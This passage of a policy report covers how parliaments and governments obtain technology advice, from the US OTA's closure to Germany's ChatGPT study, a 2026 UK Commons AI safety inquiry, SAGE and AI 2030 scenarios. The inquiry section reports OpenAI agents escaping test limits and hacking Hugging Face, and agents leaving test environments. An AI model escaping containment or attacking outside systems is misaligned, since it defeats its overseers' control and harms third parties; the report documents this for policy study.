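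Some Republicans tried to save OTA. Representative Amo Houghton proposed cutting its budget by about a third and moving what was left into the Congressional Research Service. The plan nearly succeeded, but the Librarian of Congress, who oversees that service, opposed it. President Clinton signed the bill ending OTA's funding on 19 November 1995, and the office closed within months.

Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created OTA, so in principle it could reopen the office by funding it, though party leaders would have to appoint a board, and the board a director. Congress has done something similar with the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises on how federal agencies work. It stopped funding the conference in 1995 and revived it in 2009 with $1.5 million. The conference was still small in fiscal 2019, when it received $3.1 million.

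### GAO and the Congressional Research Service

GAO now does most of the technology assessment that Congress gets. In 2019, at Congress's request, it combined its scientific staff into a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team. *Congress Bolstering Its Access to S&T Expertise* (Behrens, 2019) reported that the team had 49 people and planned to grow to as many as 140. It now has more than 100. In September 2025, GAO said it had completed nearly 40 technology assessments since 2019, a much faster rate than before. It also publishes a yearly report on emerging technologies and two-page explainers, including one on AI agents.

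The Government Accountability Office's (GAO) technology assessment team has more staff than any proposal to revive OTA is likely to fund soon. But Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, considers it "better than nothing" and not a full replacement for OTA. Critics argue that GAO is used to auditing how well programmes have worked, whereas technology assessment has to estimate what might happen. They also say its reports offer fewer policy options than OTA's did. In 2019, Representatives Mark Takano and Sean Casten, who were campaigning to revive OTA, compared it with GAO and the Congressional Research Service (CRS), saying "CRS summarizes; GAO evaluates; and the OTA anticipates." GAO's reports on emerging technologies have since weakened that distinction.

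The team's budget also depends on the rest of GAO. Duffany (2025) reports in *Bring back the OTA* that a House spending bill would have cut GAO's funding by 49%. The head of GAO warned that the agency would have to stop all technical assistance to Congress and reduce its investment in science and technology, though GAO said it would keep the team. A separate budget line would protect technology assessment from fights over GAO's audits, but OTA had its own budget line and Congress still defunded it in 1995.

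The Congressional Research Service works much faster but has less experience with long studies. In 2020 it had about 600 staff, including 320 analysts and attorneys, and answered most requests within hours, days or weeks. In 1999 it moved most of its science analysts into teams covering subjects such as energy and health. Peter Blair, who wrote a history of OTA, thinks this diluted the service's scientific expertise, while its managers believed it made the analysis more complete.

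### The 2019 study of Congress's absorptive capacity

In 2018 Congress ordered a review of the scientific advice it received. The National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA), an independent body that studies how government works, published the review in October 2019 and found that Congress had plenty of information but too few people to use it. Committee staff had fallen by 38% between 1981 and 2015. The number of hearings, where staff and members learn a subject, had fallen by 63% since the Congress of 1979 and 1980. Members' own offices were spending more time on a growing volume of messages from constituents. A separate report that year from the Belfer Center at Harvard similarly concluded that Congress receives more information than it can absorb.

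NAPA therefore recommended expanding GAO's team and the quick answers that the Congressional Research Service provides, and creating a small Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor. The new office would build Congress's "absorptive capacity", largely by helping committees recruit technical staff. This follows Cohen and Levinthal's argument that a gifted go-between is of limited use to colleagues with no background in the subject.

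The review also hurt the campaign to revive OTA. NAPA's panel didn't evaluate a revival because Congress had failed to agree on one for more than two decades and had already given the task to GAO. At a hearing, Rep. Sean Casten questioned whether the panel should have considered the politics at all. His office (2019) quotes him as saying that closing OTA had left Congress "ever more dependent on lobbyists for information." In 2019 the House voted $6 million to reopen OTA, but the final spending law left it out. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020) attributes the failure largely to NAPA's findings.

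### Fellows, briefings and lobbyists

Fellowships supply some of the missing staff. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, trains mid-career staff through its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship. Samuel Hammond, the foundation's AI policy director, says some staff arrive having been told only that their boss wants to do something on AI.

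A fellow in a member's office can help in ways an outside report can't, such as by rewriting a clause an hour before a committee meets. But unless the office hires the fellow, that knowledge leaves with them. In DellaVigna and colleagues' study, American cities likewise kept fewer of the policies they had tested once the contact for the trial had left. Some critics object that too many fellowships have links to the technology industry. Kosar thinks the fellowships do good on the whole, but asks why Congress relies on private money for staff it could hire itself.

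Company briefings fill much of the remaining gap, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Legislators should hear from companies, which know their own systems best, but it is hard to tell what a briefing leaves out. Hammond's example is Nvidia, which employs many of the people who understand AI chips and earns its revenue from the chip sales that Congress may restrict.

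Lobbyists also bring draft laws. The Federation of American Scientists describes one AI proposal circulating in Congress that would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. These thresholds might seem reasonable to a legislator without technical advice, but an evaluator would ask what test result could show that such harm was imminent. A model's score on simulated hospital networks shows what an attacker could do with it, but not whether an attack is about to happen. If "imminent" means that an attack is about to happen, the government might never be able to use the power.

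The sums involved make a rough comparison possible.

| What the money pays for | Amount a year |
|---|---|
| OTA when it closed, in today's dollars | about $45 million |
| Meta's lobbying, 2025 | $26 million |
| Google's lobbying, 2025 | $16.5 million |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's lobbying together, 2025 | $6 million |
| The request to reopen OTA in fiscal 2026 | $6 million |
| Zach Graves's estimate for an equivalent of OTA now | about $100 million |

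The four companies together spent $48.5 million, slightly more than OTA would cost at its old size. Meta and Google lobby on many subjects besides AI, so the total spent on AI was smaller. Lobbying money pays for persuasion and access more than for technical explanation. Still, a new office with $6 million would have about as much to spend on all the technologies that concern Congress as two AI companies spent on lobbying.

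### Attempts to bring OTA back

Holt repeatedly proposed new funding for OTA in the 2000s. In 2019 Takano introduced a bill to reopen it as the Congressional Office of Technology, with changes that addressed several of the old complaints. The bill would have let any member request a study, and the office would have chosen among requests by set criteria. It would also have let staff give briefings and advice on draft laws without waiting for the board. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, introduced a nearly identical bill in the Senate.

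Neither bill passed, and support in the House shrank. Takano's bill had 51 co-sponsors in 2019, including one Republican. The versions in the next two Congresses had 31 and then 11, all Democrats. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats signed a letter asking for $6 million to reopen OTA in fiscal 2026. The drop in co-sponsors fits Goldman's view that demand is the hard part, though members may also have seen little point in sponsoring a bill that kept failing.

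Two proposals in 2026 differ on whether Congress needs a new OTA. In July, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) offered a draft bill close to NAPA's idea. A Congressional Science and Technology Advisor would come from either GAO's technology team or the Congressional Research Service, with a deputy from the other. Any member could ask the advisor's office for an assessment. The office would help committees recruit specialists and could lend them its own staff. It would also hold monthly briefings with contributions from technology industry leaders. Members already hear a lot from technology companies, so the briefings would be more useful if the office's staff added what the speakers left out.

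On 29 October Takano introduced H.R. 10946, which would create the Congressional Office of Technology. *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, 2026) lists four Democratic sponsors and one Republican, Jay Obernolte, who has also helped draft a framework for regulating frontier models. The office would have to answer questions within two weeks, according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026). It could employ scientists and engineers on leave from their jobs for up to a year, and would coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid duplicating their work. The bill specifies no funding, and its sponsors introduced it with about two months left in the session.

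### Could such an office keep up with AI?

An 18-month study that began in November 2026 would appear in May 2028. By then, METR's time horizon would be about six times as long as at the start on the slower of the earlier projections and 32 times as long on the faster one. Over a two-year study, it would grow to roughly 11 or 100 times its starting length. Any chapter on what AI systems can do would be out of date on publication. Grant Tudor and Justin Warner, two former Harvard researchers, make the general point in LegBranch's *Bring back the OTA?* that OTA's long reports would suit today's pace of change even less than they suited the 1970s. A two-week answer would be much less out of date, because the horizon would grow by less than 10% while the staff wrote it.

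Much of what Congress needs to know about AI changes more slowly than time horizons do. To judge the rule discussed earlier, that a person must approve any software an AI agent writes for a hospital, a committee would need to know how hospitals check software now, who pays when it fails, and whether a reviewer can inspect an agent's work while it is in progress. Eighteen months is a reasonable time to study those questions, and most of the answers would hold whether the agent completes tasks of 160 hours or 860. Congress is also slow. It passed the polygraph law five years after OTA's review, so a careful study of AI audits might well be finished before Congress passes a law on them.

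A new office could therefore publish the two kinds of work separately. The long report would describe the institutions involved and the policy options, and give the level of AI capability at which each option stops working. For the hospital rule, that would be the level at which a single approval at the end no longer gives much protection. A short quarterly update would report the latest measurements and their uncertainty, so legislators could see which options were still viable without commissioning another study. The GAO team already produces long assessments and two-page explainers, and could try this format without a new law.

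Germany's parliamentary technology assessment office, which resembles OTA, released a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT appeared, so such an office can work faster than OTA usually did.

Working faster could also make the office less neutral. OTA earned trust partly through panels and outside review, which were also a large part of why it was slow. Two weeks is too short to recruit critics from both sides. The office could keep a standing AI panel with members from companies, unions, universities and safety groups, so that it could hear opposing views as soon as a question came in. It could also publish its short answers and correct them openly. The trouble over missile defence began with a background paper, and the Heritage Foundation was particularly worried about work that the board had neither requested nor reviewed. Short answers on AI would attract similar complaints.

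The office would need staff who can judge evaluations of AI models. The old law forbids OTA to operate laboratories or test facilities, which would probably rule out a serious programme of testing models itself. The staff would therefore rely on METR, companies and the Commerce Department's testing centre, which a bill in Congress would establish in law. They would still need some experience of running evaluations to notice, for instance, that a token limit had lowered a score.

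The 1972 act is more useful on access to confidential evidence. It let the office's board subpoena documents, and the board could withhold confidential material from the public while giving the full study to the committee that had asked for it. Under these rules, a committee might see evidence like the material Anthropic redacted from METR's 2026 assessment without making it public. A company could still fight a subpoena, and because members of Congress sometimes leak, the office would need strict rules on who could read the material.

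Letting every member of Congress ask questions would address the complaint about OTA's narrow clientele, but it would be expensive. If each of the 535 members made two requests a year, the office would receive about 20 a week. OTA's last budget paid for roughly 200 work-years, including contractors, at about $225,000 each in today's dollars. At that price, $6 million would pay for about 27 people, and each would have to answer around 40 requests a year before starting any longer study. If the same 200 work-years now cost the $100 million that Graves estimates, $6 million would pay for only 12 people. A small office would have to set priorities, perhaps by first taking questions that a Democrat and a Republican submit together. Like OTA's evenly split board, this would involve both parties equally, and it would give both a reason to defend the budget.

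Graves and Schuman prefer to divide the work. GAO would continue most of OTA's old tasks, concentrating on federal programmes and spending, while a smaller new office would look ahead at emerging technologies. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* favours one office that does both quick answers and deeper assessments. For AI there is a good argument for doing both in one office, because staff who have spent a year studying hospital software can answer a question about it in a few days. A separate quick-response team would have to start from scratch each time or ask GAO.

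None of these designs would be enough if committees had nobody to read the results. Some of the money might do more good as salaries for technical staff on the committees that handle AI, who would stay longer than fellows and know the committee's schedule. The office could lend specialists to committees drafting a bill, as the Tech CONNECT draft would allow. It could also time its updates to the spending and defence bills that committees have to write every year. A committee may find it easier to amend one of these bills than to find time for a separate law on AI, just as the American cities changed existing letters more readily than they kept new ones.

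## Technology assessment and AI inquiries in the German and British parliaments

The German and British parliaments still have offices of the kind that Congress closed. The Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB, from its German name) writes studies for the federal parliament, and the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) writes briefings for both Houses of the UK Parliament. Parliaments also investigate technology through committee inquiries, in which members question witnesses and publish recommendations. In autumn 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a report on AI safety five weeks after its first hearing on the subject.

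### An office under contract

The Bundestag hires an outside operator to run TAB and puts the contract out to tender every five years. According to TAB's annual report for 2023, the Committee on Education, Research and Technology Assessment chose the existing operator again that year. The operator is a consortium led by an institute of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, with a futures research institute and an innovation consultancy as partners.

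Under this arrangement, a dissatisfied Bundestag committee can change the operator and keep the office. Congress could cut OTA's budget or close it, but did not have this option. The arrangement also gives the operator a reason to please the committee that awards the contract.

All the parliamentary groups must agree on TAB's list of studies, so the governing majority can't set it alone. This should avoid the suspicion of bias that OTA's reliance on committee chairs caused. But the German rule probably has a drawback, since any group can hold up a study it doesn't want.

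TAB completed eight projects in 2023 and published five reports totaling 1,000 pages. It also published ten profiles of new technologies, each about ten pages long. Staff chose these topics from 36 sketches based on their public relevance and possible need for legislation. TAB can start watching a technology before the committee knows about it.

TAB's long studies take time to complete and publish. For a study of how to improve crisis forecasting and give it a fixed place in politics, TAB held a public expert discussion in 2022, finished the project in 2023 and planned to publish the report in the first half of 2024.

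### Ten weeks on ChatGPT

On 10 February 2023, the committee gave TAB two months to examine the technical, social and ethical effects of ChatGPT and comparable systems, with special attention to education (TAB, *Study launched on the impact of ChatGPT and comparable systems*, 2023). The committee published the resulting study, Albrecht (2023), *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung*, on 21 April, ten weeks after the request and less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022.

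TAB could work this fast partly because its staff already knew the subject. TAB's *Application potentials and challenges of artificial intelligence in education* shows that the office was already following AI in education, and in 2022 it had published a short profile of AI dialogue systems. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument that organisations learn most easily about subjects they partly know.

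The study also had a set occasion for its use, because when the committee ordered it, members had already planned a public meeting with experts for April. The forecasts from the American intelligence prediction market never had one.

According to TAB's *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag* (2024), Albrecht explained the development of language models and their limits, then considered possible uses in business, health, public communication and law. Albrecht saw the main benefit as the partial automation of writing, programming and translation, in sectors where little had been automated. The risks included less trustworthy information, deliberate misuse and discrimination. TAB said it aimed to identify questions for policy and public debate, so it was seeking what Weiss called conceptual use.

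OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023, about halfway through the ten weeks. Any exact account of what ChatGPT could do was then out of date, but questions such as who is responsible for a chatbot's legal advice or how schools should set essays were still relevant.

The committee held its hearing on 26 April and broadcast it live. Two of the outside experts represented the KI Bundesverband, Germany's AI industry association. Klüwer's *Thesenpapier zu ChatGPT* (2023) gave members an overview of AI and where ChatGPT fitted in. Rothe wrote in *Expertengespräch ChatGPT* that language models had been powerful for some time, that ChatGPT had brought them to a mass public, and that exponential improvements would follow. Rothe was right about the improvements, but members had good reason to be wary of such a forecast from an industry that stood to profit. Albrecht's study gave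 them an account from outside the industry.

TAB says the study drew great political and media attention. The study's clearest lasting effect was on parliament's procedure. Its success encouraged TAB to offer a short format, TA-Kompakt, for urgent topics. The committee soon ordered another short study, on nuclear fusion, which began in December 2023 and was due by March 2024.

It is harder to tell whether the ChatGPT study influenced German policy on AI. TAB counted six committee presentations in 2023, two plenary debates on its reports and 12 mentions in Bundestag documents, but these figures measure contact with members rather than influence on them.

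### POST and the European network

POST's documents are much shorter than TAB's, and doctoral students on fellowships write many of them. According to the encyclopedia article *Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology*, POST's board meets quarterly and advises on the work programme. It has six MPs who roughly reflect the balance of parties, four members of the House of Lords, senior parliamentary staff and four outside scientists or technologists, usually from the national academies. Scientists therefore have a formal voice in POST's choice of topics, whereas in Germany the parliamentary groups have to agree on TAB's topics.

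POST now also publishes "rapid response" pieces, including one in May 2026 on technology transfer and productivity. Like TA-Kompakt, these short briefings help members understand a debate while the subject is still in the news. They have less room for details that change what an AI test result means, such as the token limit.

Both offices belong to the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA), through which parliamentary offices share information and run joint projects. The network discussed generative AI at its 2023 conference in Barcelona. Its database contains an English summary of Albrecht's study, *ChatGPT and other computational models of language processing*, but the full text is only in German. A British adviser can now translate the whole study with a chatbot in minutes, so the database mainly helps advisers find out that the study exists.

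For longer inquiries, a British committee can appoint a specialist adviser to explain the subject to its members. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee had the computer scientist Mike Wooldridge as its adviser for its inquiry into large language models. Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records the Lords' November 2024 debate on the committee's report, nine months after the committee published it.

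### From an incident to a hearing

The 2026 inquiry began after an accident in July, when several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. In the letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient and how confident the government was in their safety tests.

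Onwurah also asked about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who had taken a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Few people understand both AI and government, and AI companies compete with governments to hire them.

Three days later Narayan updated Parliament on the summer's incidents. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) included one technical measurement, which came from AISI. Since late 2024, the cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably finish had become twice as long every five months, and the newest models were well ahead of this trend.

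Narayan's sentence was a fair summary, but a member would have needed help to use it, because it leaves out the success rate that counts as "reliably" and the size of the models' token budget, which affects the trend. AISI had also published the figure in May, and at one doubling every five months, models would be completing tasks more than twice as long by mid-November.

Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Narayan on 16 September about AI regulation. Narayan (2026) replied that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The committee meanwhile invited four technology companies to a hearing. Its *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) listed possible questions, including whether safety testing before release should be compulsory and whether companies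 would accept a duty to report serious incidents.

On 12 October, the day before the hearing, the House of Commons Library published a briefing for members, *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), which defined the term, described the main risks and explained the law. In 2024 Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it had not legislated for them. A 2026 act gave ministers the power to make regulations on AI safety, aimed particularly at illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used it.

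### Three panels in an afternoon

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) gives the timetable for 13 October. Members met in private for 45 minutes, then heard three panels scheduled an hour apart.

The first panel had four researchers, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, who had both left OpenAI. According to *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs* (Koopman, 2026), Kokotajlo told members that the industry was building more powerful models without knowing how to control them. He also alleged that OpenAI had stopped staff from publishing some internal research and forecasts. If so, governments are missing some forecasts by the people closest to the technology, and expertise within ministries will not make up for that. Adler described resistance inside OpenAI to calling its technology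 dangerous, but acknowledged that the culture might have changed since late 2024.

Koopman adds that a witness told members about an Anthropic employee who put the chance of AI plotting against humanity at 5%. The number is hard to use in this form because it is second-hand, and members would need to know which systems the employee meant, over what period, and what counted as plotting.

The companies gave evidence next, so members could immediately put the researchers' warnings to them. OTA similarly put people who disagreed with each other on the same panel. But at least three of the four company witnesses, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, worked in policy. They could speak for their employers on regulation but might not have known how a particular safety test worked. The four witnesses shared an hour, which gave each about 15 minutes.

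The last panel consisted of AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and two senior civil servants. The next day the committee announced a long-term inquiry. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne said senior officials had admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act.

### The ten gaps

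*Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, praises AISI's work but points out that it isn't a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation. Companies don't have to give it new models before release, tell it about incidents or act when its assessment differs from theirs. The report lists ten gaps in the British framework. To close most of these gaps, a law would have to settle a technical question.

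| Gap the committee identified | A technical question behind it |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | Which test result crosses the threshold, and under what conditions? |
| No legal power to demand access to models | How long do testers need, and with how much computing? |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Can outsiders rerun a company's tests and see the failures? |
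| Weak controls on training, containment and use inside companies | What can an agent reach from its test environment? |
| No proof of safety before release | What evidence is enough, when tests can miss dangerous behaviour? |
| No compulsory incident reporting | Which unexpected actions by an agent count as incidents? |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | What finding justifies a halt? |
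| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | How easily can users remove safeguards from a downloadable model? |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Can an investigator trace harm to a particular model? |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Mostly a legal question |

Members need help reading evidence like that in the first row. Suppose Parliament required government approval for any model with an 80% time horizon above eight hours on cyber tasks. In AISI's July tests, the leading models fell well short of that level with a small token limit and passed it easily with a large one. The same model could therefore be exempt or covered depending on the token limit, which the law might not mention.

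The committee relied on economic modelling for its claims about the benefits of AI. It cited estimates, published by the OECD, that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. It converted the top of that range into "up to" £38 billion of extra output a year and an economy £400 billion larger after ten years. The bottom of the range would give about £12 billion and £120 billion.

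The committee cited five answers from oral evidence for the claim that frontier AI is advancing faster than the ability to manage its risks. All five came within the first 23 questions, so they are almost certainly from the first panel. The witnesses had inside knowledge of how companies work, but several had left them over safety concerns and were arguing for change. AISI's doubling time would have given members a figure for how fast AI is advancing. There is no comparable measurement of the ability to manage risks, so that part of the claim has to rest on judgement.

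The evidence for gaps in containment and incident reporting is firmer, because companies themselves disclosed that agents had left their test environments. The finding on access to models isn't new. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the Commons science committee found in 2024 that AISI could not get some developers' models for testing before release. That committee asked the next government to name the developers who had refused. More than two years later, the business committee found that there was still no legal power to demand access. Parliament understood the problem early, and the delay came when ministers had to act on it.

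Liability also came up in September, when the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticised large AI developers' freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. Three committees were pursuing overlapping questions within weeks of one another, each with its own correspondence or witnesses. A standing office could give all three the same explanation of the measurements.

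The business committee recommended that ministers explain how several approaches would fit together, including laws aimed at known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. A general duty would need less revision than a numerical threshold as models improve, but a regulator or court would still need technical staff to judge whether a developer had done enough.

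The government has two months to respond to a committee's report, so its reply to *Guardrails for growth* is due in mid-January 2027. Until then, its position is the one Narayan gave in September, which ruled nothing out but did not commit the government to any new law.

### Speed, depth and influence

The German study and the two Commons inquiries differed greatly in pace.

| Work | Time taken | What followed |
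|---|---|---|
| TAB's study of ChatGPT | 10 weeks from request to publication | A public hearing five days later, and a new short format |
| Commons science committee's inquiry into AI governance | 19 months | Its finding on access to models recurred in 2026 |
| *Guardrails for growth* | 5 weeks from first hearing to publication | A government reply due in January 2027 |

The longer Commons inquiry ran from October 2022 to May 2024 (UK Parliament, *Oral evidence transcript*, 2023). The five-week figure understates the business committee's preparation, because it had been examining AI and the workforce earlier in 2026. The committee, then called the Business and Trade Committee, had opened that inquiry with two academics, Neil Lawrence and Wendy Hall. TAB's ten weeks also leave out its earlier work on AI in education.

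An inquiry can make people answer questions in public. TAB can describe how a company tests its models, but the British committee could ask the company's representatives about it directly, and then ask the officials responsible for overseeing the company. The committee can also make recommendations that ministers have to answer. A standing office has more time to explain a subject, and nobody expects it to find someone at fault, but members may do nothing with the explanation.

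The German committee ordered a study and scheduled a hearing on it at the same time. The British committee could do something similar in 2027. It has asked for evidence on a global convention on AI safety, which it wants the British government to pursue during the UK's G20 presidency that year. It also plans to keep the AI inquiry open, time its reports to government decisions and track whether ministers carry out its recommendations.

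Before the next hearing, the committee could ask POST for a short paper on what a convention would have to measure, with the token limits and success rates stated. The paper's author could brief members in the private meeting beforehand, and POST could update the paper each time the committee reviewed its recommendations.

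## The UK Government Office for Science and its AI 2030 scenarios

While TAB and POST explain technology to legislators, British ministers get their scientific advice from inside the executive, through a network of advisers who connect departments with researchers. The Covid-19 pandemic tested this network severely, because ministers had to act on forecasts from epidemic models that few of them understood. The network's central office, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), has since published two sets of scenarios for AI in 2030.

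### Chief scientific advisers and SAGE

The Government Chief Scientific Adviser leads the network, advises the prime minister and cabinet, and reports to the head of the civil service. GO-Science, part of the science department, supports the adviser. Most departments also have their own chief scientific adviser, who knows what the department has to decide and can pass questions to colleagues elsewhere. This follows Cohen and Levinthal's advice to avoid relying on a single gatekeeper.

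In an emergency, the chief adviser can convene the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which has no permanent members. The chair invites experts from universities, government and industry to suit the crisis. SAGE gives scientific advice and leaves policy to ministers. During the pandemic it met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists contributed. Officials from the Treasury, 10 Downing Street and other departments attended as observers. They could ask questions and were there to report back to their own organisations.

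These details come from Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, a report of the public inquiry into the UK's handling of Covid-19. Hallett also reports that Northern Ireland had no chief scientific adviser for its government as a whole. The health department's adviser, Ian Young, was ill from 12 February to 23 March 2020, and nobody set up a group to interpret SAGE's papers for Northern Irish ministers until Young did so on 27 April. Scottish ministers could not put questions directly to SAGE's scientists, so the first minister, Nicola Sturgeon, asked for a Scottish group that could explain and supplement SAGE's advice.

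### From several models to one view

A subgroup of SAGE called SPI-M-O supplied most of the epidemic modelling. Teams at Imperial College London, the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, Warwick, Exeter and elsewhere ran their own models, then compared and challenged each other's results at the group's meetings. The group then sent SAGE an agreed statement. SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020) is dated 20 March, three days before the first national lockdown. Angela McLean, who co-chaired the group and is now the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that SAGE members then challenged the evidence themselves.

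The way models are combined affects what a reader learns from them. Suppose three teams estimate that infections double every three, four and five days. Starting from 1,000 infections, the slowest estimate gives about 18,000 after three weeks and the fastest gives 128,000. The average doubling time of four days gives 38,000. A minister who saw only that average would not know that one team expected more than three times as many infections. Reporting the full range of three to five days would be more honest, but the range looks narrow to anyone who doesn't calculate the resulting infections.

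SAGE's main written product was its minutes, which gave a single agreed view. The practice followed a 2010 review of the swine flu pandemic, which recommended that ministers receive a unified statement of the science. Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, defended it before the inquiry, arguing that a prime minister given several opinions would ask which one to believe and end up relying on one person. Graham Medley, SPI-M-O's other co-chair, estimated that reaching agreement took two days at most.

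Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist in the group, objected that the minutes left out minority views and so steered ministers towards a limited set of options. The chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, and the chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, described the range of opinion to the prime minister in person, but that helped only those in the room. SAGE sometimes rated its confidence in a finding, and Whitty later said it should have done so from the start.

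Hallett concluded that, on balance, the consensus method worked, and recommended that future minutes state how confident the group is, explain what causes the uncertainty and offer ministers a range of options. Another document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) argues for publishing SAGE's minutes and evidence so that outsiders can find mistakes.

### Who could question the models?

Many readers found the advice hard to follow. Helen MacNamara, then deputy cabinet secretary, told the inquiry that many ministers lacked confidence in their ability to understand technical material. Vallance wrote in a private diary that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, found relative and absolute risk almost impossible to understand. In July 2020 he wrote that Johnson struggled with doubling times and "just couldn't get it". Vallance wrote these notes at night to relieve stress, so they are unguarded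 and give only his side. But he gave similar evidence in public, and added that Johnson was not unique.

Ministers also had trouble seeing the limits of the models. Most models assumed that people's behaviour would stay constant unless the government imposed a new measure, but people changed their behaviour substantially and often unpredictably. Ministers don't need much mathematics to understand that assumption, but someone has to point it out to them.

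Ministers sometimes sought other opinions, as on 20 September 2020, when Johnson met scientists who disagreed with the official advice. But they usually questioned the science only through the chief advisers, and Hallett doubted whether the officials who observed SAGE felt able to challenge its minutes. Officials who accept a single agreed view without being able to test it are poorly prepared if it is wrong. The Institute for Government, a think tank, highlights the inquiry's findings that the government's Covid taskforce was closed to outside voices, that the Treasury should have been more open to different modelling, and that scientists, including Vallance, were wrong to advise against early lockdowns.

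The government also communicated poorly with the scientists. Vallance said that it often asked questions too detailed for the evidence, and requests to model very specific policies overwhelmed SPI-M-O. Departments approached subgroups directly, sometimes with almost impossible deadlines. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, said that the group was slow to model lockdowns in detail because it was unclear whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. As a result, ministers had less analysis of lockdown when they chose it soon afterwards.

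Scientists also rarely learned what happened to their work. James Rubin, who chaired the group on behaviour, said that its advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole". The chief advisers did not tell SAGE what ministers discussed, which protected the scientists from political pressure but left them unable to improve their answers.

The system improved when more people worked as translators between scientists and policymakers. In summer 2020 GO-Science and the Covid taskforce began sorting and tracking requests, and from December the taskforce's leader attended SAGE and SPI-M-O meetings, which gave the modellers a better idea of which policies were conceivable. In its response to the inquiry, the UK government lists a failure "to turn scientific advice into coherent policy" among the failures of the period.

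### Building the AI 2030 scenarios

SAGE usually gave ministers one view of a crisis already under way. For AI, GO-Science chose to describe several possible futures without saying which it expected.

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) developed the first set of scenarios for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. It outlined a range of scenarios in a discussion paper that October, but did not publish the full report, dated January 2024, until 28 April 2025, when it added the report to the discussion paper's page as an annex (UK government, 2023).

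*AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes how the Government Office for Science developed its scenarios. With help from more than 70 experts, staff listed 27 things about AI's future that were both important and uncertain, and grouped them into five "critical uncertainties": capability, access, safety, use and international relations. They then described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each. Capability, for example, could range from gradual improvement to an early form of artificial general intelligence.

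Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 combinations. GO-Science narrowed these to 13 using morphological analysis, a way of checking which outcomes can plausibly occur together. Ruling out any one of the 40 pairs of outcomes removes eight of the 32 combinations. Experts then voted for the five that seemed most diverse and interesting. Staff replaced some of the extremes with intermediate scores and wrote a story for each scenario.

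GO-Science published its second set of scenarios, *AI Scenarios 2030*, on 15 June 2026, after working with AISI and the science department. The new set reuses the 2023 framework with new evidence and rewritten stories. The framework now has six critical uncertainties because the team separated job losses from the spread of AI in response to peer reviewers' comments. Each uncertainty has a five-point scale.

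GO-Science set the scores relative to what was plausible at the time, so scores from the two sets aren't comparable. A capability score of 1 in the 2026 set, for example, still means systems much stronger than those of mid-2026.

Twelve departments and AISI took part in the workshops for the 2026 set, which made the scenarios more likely to address the departments' questions. The outside reviewers came from universities, think tanks and companies including Google DeepMind and IBM. The published list includes no trade union, although jobs are central to the scenarios. By the standards of Cash and colleagues, that is a possible weakness in legitimacy.

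### Five versions of 2030

Progress in AI capabilities slows in the *Slow Burn* and *Open Frontier* scenarios, continues in *Augmented Growth* and *Transformation Economy*, and accelerates sharply in *Take-Off*.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
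| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

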